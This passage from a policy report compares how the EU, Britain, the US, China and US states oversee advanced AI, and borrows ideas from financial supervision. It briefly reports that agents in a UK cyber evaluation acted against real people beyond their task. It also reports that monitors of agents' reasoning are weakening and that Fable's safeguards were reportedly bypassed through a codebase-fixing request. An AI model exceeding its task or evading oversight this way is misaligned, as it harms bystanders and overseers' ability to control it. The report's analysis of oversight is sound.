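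The DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) considers geopolitics as one reason for the delays, and the United States government has pressed the EU to enforce the DSA less strictly. Enforcement that takes 19 to 28 months would be a serious problem for AI, because a provider may replace its model several times before the Commission reaches a decision.

### Where platforms changed

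The quickest result came in April 2024, over a feature of the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case and announced that it intended to suspend the feature. TikTok suspended the feature itself within two days, and its promise to withdraw it became binding 105 days after the case opened. The Commission had only one feature to deal with and could threaten to suspend it before finishing its investigation.

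Other changes have been narrower or are too recent to judge. The Commission accepted action plans from X in July 2026 and Temu in October. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*, Meta promises to make it easier to report illegal content and complain about moderation decisions. These are real improvements in procedure, but nobody has yet shown that Temu's plan reduces the number of unsafe toys reaching European children. In *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the European Commission also preliminarily found that Temu's measures against illegal products are inadequate.

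### Four levels of systemic risk

Despite this record, some scholars think the DSA has the better concept of systemic risk. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) start from finance, where the term refers to failures that spread from bank to bank until they endanger the whole system. They identify systemic risk by four features: a large scale, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possibly irreversible effects, and connections that make the outcome hard to predict. They then distinguish four levels at which AI could create such a risk.

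Many organisations rely on the same model, so one fault affects all of them, as in the earlier example of 1,000 deployers sharing a model.

Several different models can fail together, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. Banks using such models might all sell the same shares at once.

A platform spreads what a model produces, and users' reactions may encourage more of it. The paper's main example is Grok, the chatbot built into X, which users asked to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

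A model becomes part of how an institution, such as a public body or a bank, makes decisions. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but 60% of the offences police recorded in the past were in the first. If software sends 60% of patrols there, and officers record crime where they patrol, next year's records will again show 60%, so the software would look accurate every year.

An evaluation of a single model under the AI Act could entirely miss the problem with police patrols, because the error comes from how the police collect their data.

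### Is the AI Act's definition too narrow?

Hacker and colleagues object to two conditions in the Act's definition. One is that a systemic risk must be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A strict reading would exclude most types of harm, because older models can also cause them, while a loose reading would include anything that advanced models do, even writing ordinary text. They conclude that "specific" most likely means that the most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater than less advanced models do.

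Under this interpretation, whether a model's risk counts as systemic depends, oddly, on how dangerous other models are. Heron's model, without safeguards, raised the expected number of successful attacks on hospitals from 2 to 6 a year. If older models had already raised it to 5.8, Heron's would add only 0.2, and the risk might not count as systemic even though hospitals would still face 6 expected attacks a year. Because the standard rises with the technology, a model can also stop counting as a source of systemic risk although its dangers have not changed.

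False statements are the paper's clearest example. In a 2024 study it cites, GPT-3.5 invented 40% of the references it gave and the more advanced GPT-4 invented 29%. Both models are now obsolete, but a fault that becomes rarer as models improve is still hard to call specific to the best ones. The total harm can still grow if the better model is used more. At those rates, a million references from GPT-3.5 would include 400,000 invented ones, while ten million from GPT-4 would include 2.9 million.

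The other condition is a significant impact on the EU market. This makes sense in a law based on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, but it fits badly with harms such as humiliation or the loss of trust in elections. Hacker and colleagues would interpret "market" broadly, to include the rights that EU law protects within it. They point out that the DSA has the same legal basis but no such condition.

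They tested both laws on three kinds of harm:

| Harm | DSA | AI Act's rules on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination at scale | Covered explicitly | Covered, in their view, though evidence on whether advanced models are more biased is mixed |
| False statements by AI | Covered when the AI is part of a very large platform or search engine | Doubtful |
| Environmental damage | Arguably covered | Covered, in their view, because advanced models use far more energy |

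The Act therefore covers two of the three by their own reading. The definition is less of an obstacle than the paper's general argument suggests, and much of the problem is that the Code of Practice's compulsory list is too short.

The DSA's rules on systemic risk also have a threshold, based on the number of users. A small website that digitally undresses people in photographs falls outside these rules because too few people use it, just as an older image model falls outside the AI Act's upper tier because it is not advanced enough. The EU closed the gap for undressing systems in December 2026 by banning them regardless of size.

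Hacker and colleagues propose removing both conditions from the definition and want assessments under both laws to address collective harms explicitly. Until legislators remove the conditions, guidelines or a new recital could clarify that an impact on the market includes an impact on fundamental rights.

One useful proposal is to separate the definition of systemic risk from the question of which companies must assess it, since the AI Act combines the two. Legislators could then define the risk broadly and still limit the duties to models above a certain level of computing power or capability, or to companies above a certain size.

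### The case for a short list

Hacker and colleagues acknowledge several good reasons to concentrate on a few severe risks. Clear thresholds show companies whether the law applies to them, spare small firms and let regulators focus on the most likely sources of harm. When experts negotiated the Code of Practice, one concern was that a wider list of risks would make it harder for providers to predict their costs.

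A wider list also makes disagreements harder to settle. The paper cites Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can legitimately describe the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, and that neither regulators nor companies have a principled way to choose between them. It also cites Palumbo, who worries about how much political discretion such vague terms give officials. Deciding whether a model can break into a test network requires much less discretion than deciding whether it has damaged public debate.

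The DSA's record supports this case. The Commission has fined two companies over products it could test, while civil society groups found no real progress in assessments of risks to elections. The AI Office has only a few dozen people to evaluate models, so it might achieve more by checking four risks thoroughly than by reading 20 vague chapters.

But the Code's short list includes harmful manipulation, which can be hard to test. A study of a small shift in votes might need more than 300,000 participants, as the earlier calculation showed. The list omits large-scale discrimination, which is often easier to measure because researchers can submit thousands of identical job applications under different names and compare the results. The argument from testability is therefore a reason to revise the list, perhaps by adding discrimination in hiring or lending.

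A sensible compromise would keep the definition broad but require detailed tests only where good tests exist. For other risks, the AI Office could ask for less, such as figures on how many people use a model for news or medical advice. Companies have each chosen their own definitions and methods under the DSA, so the AI Office could also prescribe a common format.

### The first chatbot under both laws

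Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine made it the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules. The Commission lists it with 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, and in November the list included no other stand-alone chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so the DSA's duty to assess systemic risks does not yet apply to ChatGPT.

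The 159.1 million figure counts only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. It is unclear whether the DSA also covers conversations in which the chatbot answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". They suggest that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, because Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems". The question matters for mental health because a lonely teenager may talk to ChatGPT for hours without searching.

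Designation will also let vetted researchers request OpenAI's data to study, for example, which news sites ChatGPT cites and whether those sites lose readers. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using this right to investigate the AI summaries in Google's search results. For now, the public may learn more about ChatGPT's effects on society through the DSA than through the AI Act.

### When a model sits inside a platform

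A chatbot or image generator inside a very large platform has to satisfy both the DSA and the AI Act. Recital 118 of the AI Act reduces the overlap. If a platform manages its risks under the DSA, the authorities should presume that it has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus puts the assessment under the Digital Services Act (DSA) first. Under recital 32, the Commission's DSA team may ask for the AI Office's opinion, and each must take account of any final fine the other has imposed for the same conduct.

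This saves a company from writing two similar reports, but it works only if the DSA assessment mentions the AI. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok on X in January 2026, and as of early November its list showed no findings.

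Hacker and colleagues propose that each assessment take account of the other. A platform would examine how a model changes the risks of its feed, and the model's provider would examine what happens when the feed shows the model's output to millions of people. Both would also look for risks that arise only when the two are combined. A model that writes one false story in 10,000 may look acceptable in a test, but a feed that favours surprising stories could make that story the most widely read.

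The Omnibus makes it harder for officials to combine the two assessments. Under Recital 32, they may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Suppose Heron also owned a large social network and had sent the AI Office a report describing a test in which its model wrote unusually persuasive political posts. The Commission's DSA team could not use that report in a case against the network without Heron's consent, even though the AI Office is also part of the Commission.

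The restriction has a fair purpose, since a company that answers one inquiry should know what its answers may be used for. The DSA team could also demand the test results from the network directly, but it would need to know that they existed. It is unclear whether the AI Office could tell its colleagues about them, or how it could give a useful opinion without drawing on what it had read. The Commission could remove much of this doubt by publishing a rule that lets each team tell the other which documents to request.

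## How oversight is arranged outside the EU

The EU gave market supervision and systemic risk assessment to one office under one law. Other governments have split these tasks between separate bodies, and the body that knows most about a model often has no power over it. Britain's testers cannot order a company to do anything. In the United States, one part of the Commerce Department tests models, another has used export controls to take two models off the market, and the National Security Agency decides in secret which models need special handling.

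### Britain tests and publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. It has no statutory powers, so it can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees, and it cannot order changes, delay a launch or impose a fine. In July 2024 the government said it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament had passed no such law by early December 2026. British regulators apply existing laws on data protection, finance or medicines to AI products, but none supervises the models themselves.

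The institute's influence therefore depends on what it finds and publishes. On 1 December it reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is the hardest it has built. The network it used in April was small and weakly defended, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), while Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

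| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this network is at least about 78%. A model with a lower rate would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. More runs would add little. The main doubts are about the test conditions, because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start.

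The institute measured what the model can do but not the share of criminals the safeguards would stop, which was the figure that mattered most in Heron's case. A price of $168 a network would deter hardly anyone, so a lot depends on that share.

The institute ran these tests from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched the model, and published the results about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute agreed. If the institute had thought the launch unsafe, it could have told OpenAI, warned ministers or said so publicly, but it had no power to stop the launch.

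Its second December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, covers how companies monitor AI agents. They often have one AI model read what another does and the reasoning text it writes while planning, so that they can block it before it causes harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this possible during tests of unreleased models. They found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

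Monitoring matters because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If monitors miss more of what an agent does, a company is less likely to stop it in time, and investigators have less evidence after an incident.

The AI Security Institute has also had an accident during a cyber evaluation. It had given agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it could resume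 most of the work. The European Commission could usefully adopt some of these measures before its first evaluation.

### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does similar work in the United States. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, writes that CAISI lacks the resources and statutory backing it needs. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Pour Demain's 160 European staff would cost more than five times as much, assuming €350,000 each including computing.

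OpenAI and Anthropic have let CAISI test their models since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. In 2025, it found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

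The public may hear less about CAISI's assessments in future. A week after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing them while the government implemented the order. According to Tillipman, testing continued internally.

### The June order

Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure in several steps:

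1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is above it, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can repair their systems early.

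The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, and Tillipman reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, after technology leaders objected. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, had suggested a system like the one for approving new medicines. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the industry and other parts of the White House resisted that idea.

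The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not become a covered model for being unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen. By contrast, a provider that follows the EU's Code of Practice has to assess biological risk, loss of control and manipulation in addition to cyber risk. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA has no remedy under it.

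Little is known outside the process about how the White House framework for testing AI models works. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents anyway.

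There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers who knew them could train their models to pass. That reason doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers or how a company can object.

### Export controls as an emergency brake

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it had a much stronger tool by issuing another order, described earlier, that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all its customers.

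The government never published its directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department notify a company privately that it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such notices about chip sales to China. The directive shut out every foreign national, including those living in the United States, which was unprecedented.

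This kind of oversight suits AI poorly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government how to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said that other public models could find them too. The government has not published its own account, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the order.

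Before the launch, Anthropic had also submitted Fable to voluntary testing by the US government, the British institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. None of them found a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. The government's participation in these tests did not protect Anthropic when another concern came up later.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more widely with the government. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

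### Is it a licence?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) that these measures amount to a "de facto AI model licensing system". He makes the case in more detail in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center.

Conner argues from the order of events that several steps together create a licensing system, though none does so alone. The government took Anthropic's models off the market on 12 June. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a competitor's models taken off the market.

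*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion in June. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

The administration says the framework is voluntary. In the order, it explicitly disclaims licensing and promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". A defender could add that OpenAI agreed to a request, and that export controls are an old power aimed at national security. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He mainly objects that one president can decide such things in secret and could favour friendly companies.

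He is right about the pressure on companies, but "licence" implies protections that American developers lack. A company that applies for a licence knows the criteria, gets a decision and can usually challenge a refusal. Once licensed, it can sell its product with some confidence. American developers do, however, have more freedom than a licensing system would allow, since a company willing to take the risk can still release a model without asking. The evidence for this pattern comes from two companies in one summer, so it is hard to say how the government will treat the next model.

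Tillipman expects US federal purchasing to compel developers to have their models tested. The leading developers all want to sell to the federal government, which can give an advantage to bidders whose models have been through its testing. That advantage can become a requirement. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, began as guidance, became a practical condition for selling to agencies and later entered the law. A company that sells nothing to the government could still be affected if its customers sell to the government.

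Conner leaves open whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, the British institute could lose its early access. The institute tested an unreleased OpenAI model in November, so there is evidently no complete ban.

### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for the upper tier. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

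These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

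New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar frameworks, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law lets state officials demand a model and test it. They can compare a company's conduct with what it published, so they are checking compliance with a risk assessment that the company wrote itself. The fines are also small. In the earlier example of a company with €200 billion in turnover, the EU's ceiling was €6 billion, several thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

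The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws in general. An executive order of December 2025 directs the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to act against them (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). The order does not override any state law and could not do so by itself, as the legal research institute LawAI points out. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That case does not concern California's or New York's frontier rules, which remain law unless Congress or a court overturns them.

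### China checks services before launch

China comes closest to requiring permission in advance. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that includes any general chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the system with its local offices and can have a service suspended if it breaks the rules. The number of its staff who do this work does not appear to be public. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

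A technical standard first issued in 2024 lists 31 risks that the assessment covers, including content that threatens the state, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions. When testers draw 1,000 of them at random, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

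These pass rates make sense for offensive or inaccurate answers, but not for catastrophic ones. A model that gave 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 would pass even if one of them were a working recipe for a nerve agent. The rules also exclude services not offered to the public in China, so a company can develop a model, use it internally or sell it only abroad without this assessment.

Chinese institutions study the more extreme risks. A national governance framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but only as guidance. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication, and found that none had crossed its "red lines". It is not publicly known whether regulators run such tests before they let a service launch.

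### Bodies that assess and supervise no one

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects national testers. Its members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Christoph describes its work as developing shared approaches to testing and documentation. In 2025 several members tested the same AI agents together to compare testing methods. The network has no power over companies and no access to models beyond what its members can obtain.

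That work is useful because, if the British institute and the AI Office measured cyber ability the same way, the AI Office could use a British result as a reason to open its own evaluation and would not have to spend five months building a test network.

The International AI Safety Report, backed by about 30 governments, is a review of the scientific evidence by independent experts. It relies mainly on published research. The 2026 edition sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to the Center for American Progress, systemic risks, such as mass job losses, "arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy".

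The EU uses "systemic risk" in almost the opposite way. Under the AI Act, help with a biological weapon is a standard systemic risk, but the report classes it as misuse. The report's standard systemic risks include mass unemployment, which the EU's Code of Practice does not require providers to assess. Two officials who agree that a model poses "systemic risk" may therefore have different dangers in mind.

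Similarly, the UN's scientific panel of 40 experts can tell governments what the evidence suggests, but it cannot ask a company for a model or make anyone act on its advice.

### Asking and ordering

| Body | Can it demand a model for testing? | Can it stop or restrict a model? | A documented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | GPT-6.2 Astra beat its hardest network in 12 of 12 runs |
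| CAISI | No | No | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, fixed within a business day |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Not under the June directive | Yes | Two models withdrawn for 19 days |
| California's attorney general | No | No, but can seek fines | Large developers must publish their frameworks |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Requires an assessment before public launch | Yes | 346 services registered by March 2025 |
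| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Requests for information, but no announced evaluation |

Voluntary access has so far produced better public evidence than legal powers about what leading models can do. In October the AI Office privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models becoming harder to monitor. In December the British institute, which cannot compel companies to cooperate, published findings on the same subject from its own tests. However, the institute has been doing this work for three years, while the AI Office had held its powers for only four months by December.

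The Zero Energy result is a limited test of voluntary access, because it confirmed a rating that OpenAI had already given its own model. A finding that the company disputed would be a harder test, since the company could then refuse to share its next model. An institute that depends on companies for continued access has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks it to be.

The companies that agree to testing may also be the ones whose models are least likely to have serious flaws. Suppose eight of ten companies volunteer their leading models, each of which has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw. The other two refuse, and their models each have a 50% chance. The expected number of flaws is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 among the volunteers and 2 × 0.5 = 1 among the others. Even if testers found every flaw in the models they could examine, they would cover 80% of the models but catch only 29% of the expected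 flaws. These figures are invented, but the problem exists whenever companies can refuse without penalty.

Compulsory access is meant to reach those other two companies. It is also meant to secure things that even a cooperative company might hesitate to hand over, such as a model's weights or the right to test without the company logging the tests. An official who finds a problem can then order a remedy. Compulsion may reduce goodwill, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to have its lawyers answer and to provide only what the law demands.

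There is little public evidence so far of what compulsory testing achieves. The AI Office has announced no evaluation, China publishes little about what its assessments find, and the American order against Anthropic was compulsory but was not a test. That order led to new safeguards within three weeks, but nobody outside the government and the company can say how much danger they removed. The ChatGPT Agent case is better evidence that testing helps, since testers found a specific flaw and OpenAI fixed it, although the company also had strong commercial reasons to do so. Nobody has yet published results for the same model from both a voluntary and a compulsory test.

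## What financial supervision suggests for AI

Financial authorities also divide oversight into two tasks. In microprudential supervision, they check whether each firm is sound, for example whether a bank has enough capital from its shareholders to absorb losses. In macroprudential supervision, they look for dangers that firms create together, even when each one looks sound.

Suppose ten banks each have €1 billion of capital and hold €10 billion of the same property bonds. The bonds lose 4% of their value, which costs each bank €400 million. All ten are still solvent, and each decides to sell some bonds to reduce its risk. Because they all sell at once, the price falls another 7%. That costs each bank about €670 million more, and all ten are now insolvent. A supervisor who checked any one of them after the first fall would have found a weakened but solvent bank responding sensibly.

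Similarly, nobody in 2008 had an overview of the whole market for structured credit, the bonds that banks had built out of bundled mortgages and other loans (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*).

These two tasks match the AI Act's less closely than their names suggest. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) classes current work on frontier AI, such as dangerous-capability tests and companies' safety policies, as microprudential because it deals with one model or one release at a time. By that standard, much of what the AI Act calls systemic risk assessment is also microprudential. Heron, the imaginary provider, had to consider harm to the whole of society, but only from its own model.

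### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) created a separate body for macroprudential oversight, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which is based in Frankfurt and chaired by the president of the European Central Bank (ECB). The ESRB identifies risks to the financial system as a whole and tells the authorities that can act on them. It does not supervise individual banks and cannot impose fines.

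The board has 37 votes. The ECB has two, and each of the 27 member states has one, usually cast by the governor of its national central bank. The rest belong to the Commission, the EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, and the chairs and two vice-chairs of the ESRB's advisory committees. No member may work in the financial industry or for a national government.

The ESRB gets its data from other authorities, not from banks. If it wanted to know how many banks held the property bonds in the example, it would first ask the European Banking Authority for totals that do not identify individual banks. To get figures for a named bank, it would have to explain why that bank matters to the whole system. The Banking Authority can ask once for a better explanation, but must then provide the data.

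A 2025 amendment also requires the ESRB to share such information with another authority that requests it and is entitled to it under EU law. The rule for AI is stricter, because the Commission needs a company's consent before it can use information gathered under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act.

When the ESRB finds a significant risk, it can issue a warning, which needs a simple majority of the members present. It can also recommend action to the EU, a government or a supervisor. A recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast and must include a timetable. The recipient then has to "act or explain", which means telling the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission what it has done, or justifying doing nothing. If the ESRB finds the answer inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council, but it cannot impose the measure itself.

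The duty to act or explain does not cover warnings. The AI Act's Scientific Panel lacks even this limited guarantee, because the AI Office may close the Panel's alerts without giving reasons.

### Have the warnings worked?

The best evidence comes from housing. The ESRB warned several countries in 2016 that household debt and house prices could endanger their financial systems, and in 2019 it sent recommendations to six of them. The ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023) assesses what they had done by October 2022:

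| Grade | Countries |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | Finland, Luxembourg, Sweden |
| Largely compliant | Belgium, Netherlands |
| Partially compliant | Denmark |

The recommendations contained 18 points, and the countries acted on 13. They did nothing about four, though the assessors accepted their reasons for two. The remaining point depended on a law that had not been passed.

That is a respectable record for a body that cannot force authorities to comply. Compliance with another recommendation, on the extra capital that banks should build up during credit booms, was also high, with every authority fully or largely compliant, according to A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024).

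But housing market risks remained elevated in all six countries, and in most of them house prices kept rising until 2022. The assessors examined whether structural reforms were going in the right direction, but not whether they were enough. Prices might have risen even more without the recommendations, and the pandemic makes the period hard to interpret. Still, the report is much better evidence that governments responded to the recommendations than that homeowners or banks became safer.

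It also took a long time. Six years passed between the first warnings and the state of affairs that the final report describes.

Other research suggests that warnings and lending limits can change behaviour. *The impact of warnings published in a financial stability report* (2017) documents that after Chile's central bank warned about the property market in 2012, banks made fewer mortgages that were large relative to the home's value. *How Effective is Macroprudential Policy*, an International Monetary Fund paper, examined 99 lending limits in EU countries between 1990 and 2018. The limits generally restrained house prices and credit, and the link was stronger for legally binding ones. But the effect peaked only after three years, during which developers could release several generations of AI models.

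The ESRB's own judgement is more positive. The ESRB (2024) announced a review that found it "successfully fulfilling its mandate", but the review's chair, the head of Finland's central bank, sits on the ESRB's board. The review also asked for better access to data.

### A warning about AI

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (June 2026) concerns models that can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. A software company often has 90 days to repair a flaw before the person who found it makes it public. But the most capable models can now turn a flaw into a working attack within minutes or hours, and they are likely to find many more flaws than people did.

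Banks normally test a software patch before they install it, because a bad one can take down their systems. If dozens of urgent patches arrive together, a bank has to leave some flaws unpatched or skip some of the tests. Either choice may be reasonable for one bank, but many banks use the same software, so they could all be exposed to the same attack or install the same faulty patch.

The warning also describes how financial firms rely on the same few AI providers, which in turn rely on cloud companies and widely used open-source components. According to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The ECB, as banking supervisor, asked the largest banks for action plans by 31 October. It is too early to tell whether the plans have made the banks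 safer.

The AI Office would have struggled to produce this warning by testing models. A test can show that a model finds software flaws, but much of the danger the ESRB describes comes from how banks repair their systems and how many banks use the same software.

### Buffers for AI companies

In a paper presented at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Mehta tries to apply macroprudential methods to the AI companies themselves. The paper covers models that companies use internally, for example to do research or write code. These models are often more capable than the ones on sale, and regulators know less about them.

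The proposed system has two layers. The first handles reports:

1. "Finders", such as a company's own testers, outside researchers or a government institute, report a dangerous ability, a security breach or signs that a model is escaping control.
2. A government coordinator judges how serious the report is and whether similar ones have come from other companies.
3. The coordinator sends it to a group of "defenders" for that kind of threat, who already have a plan for the first steps, such as cutting a model's network access.

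Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and CAISI, the government's testing centre, assess them. The AI Office could coordinate in the EU. Neither American body can currently require such reports, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot. A company might hesitate to volunteer bad news to the department that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Mehta recognises that a government could misuse the reports and proposes legal limits on how it may use them.

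The second layer borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules agreed after the 2008 crisis, which require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. In Mehta's version, a company with a riskier model needs stronger safeguards, which the paper calls buffers. Three measures determine how strong these buffers must be.

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

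ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the score of the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the sector.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have tried to break the model:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

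An hour counts in full only if the tester is independent and has full access to the model.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) also runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, for example whether it still refuses a harmful request during a long task. The paper describes what goes into the score but gives no formula.

### Model X

Mehta works through a hypothetical Model X, which a leading company uses as a research agent. All the numbers are illustrative. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The model has many tools and a lasting memory but may not release code by itself, so A is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a system that feeds the company's products, so R is 0.15. This gives

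ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

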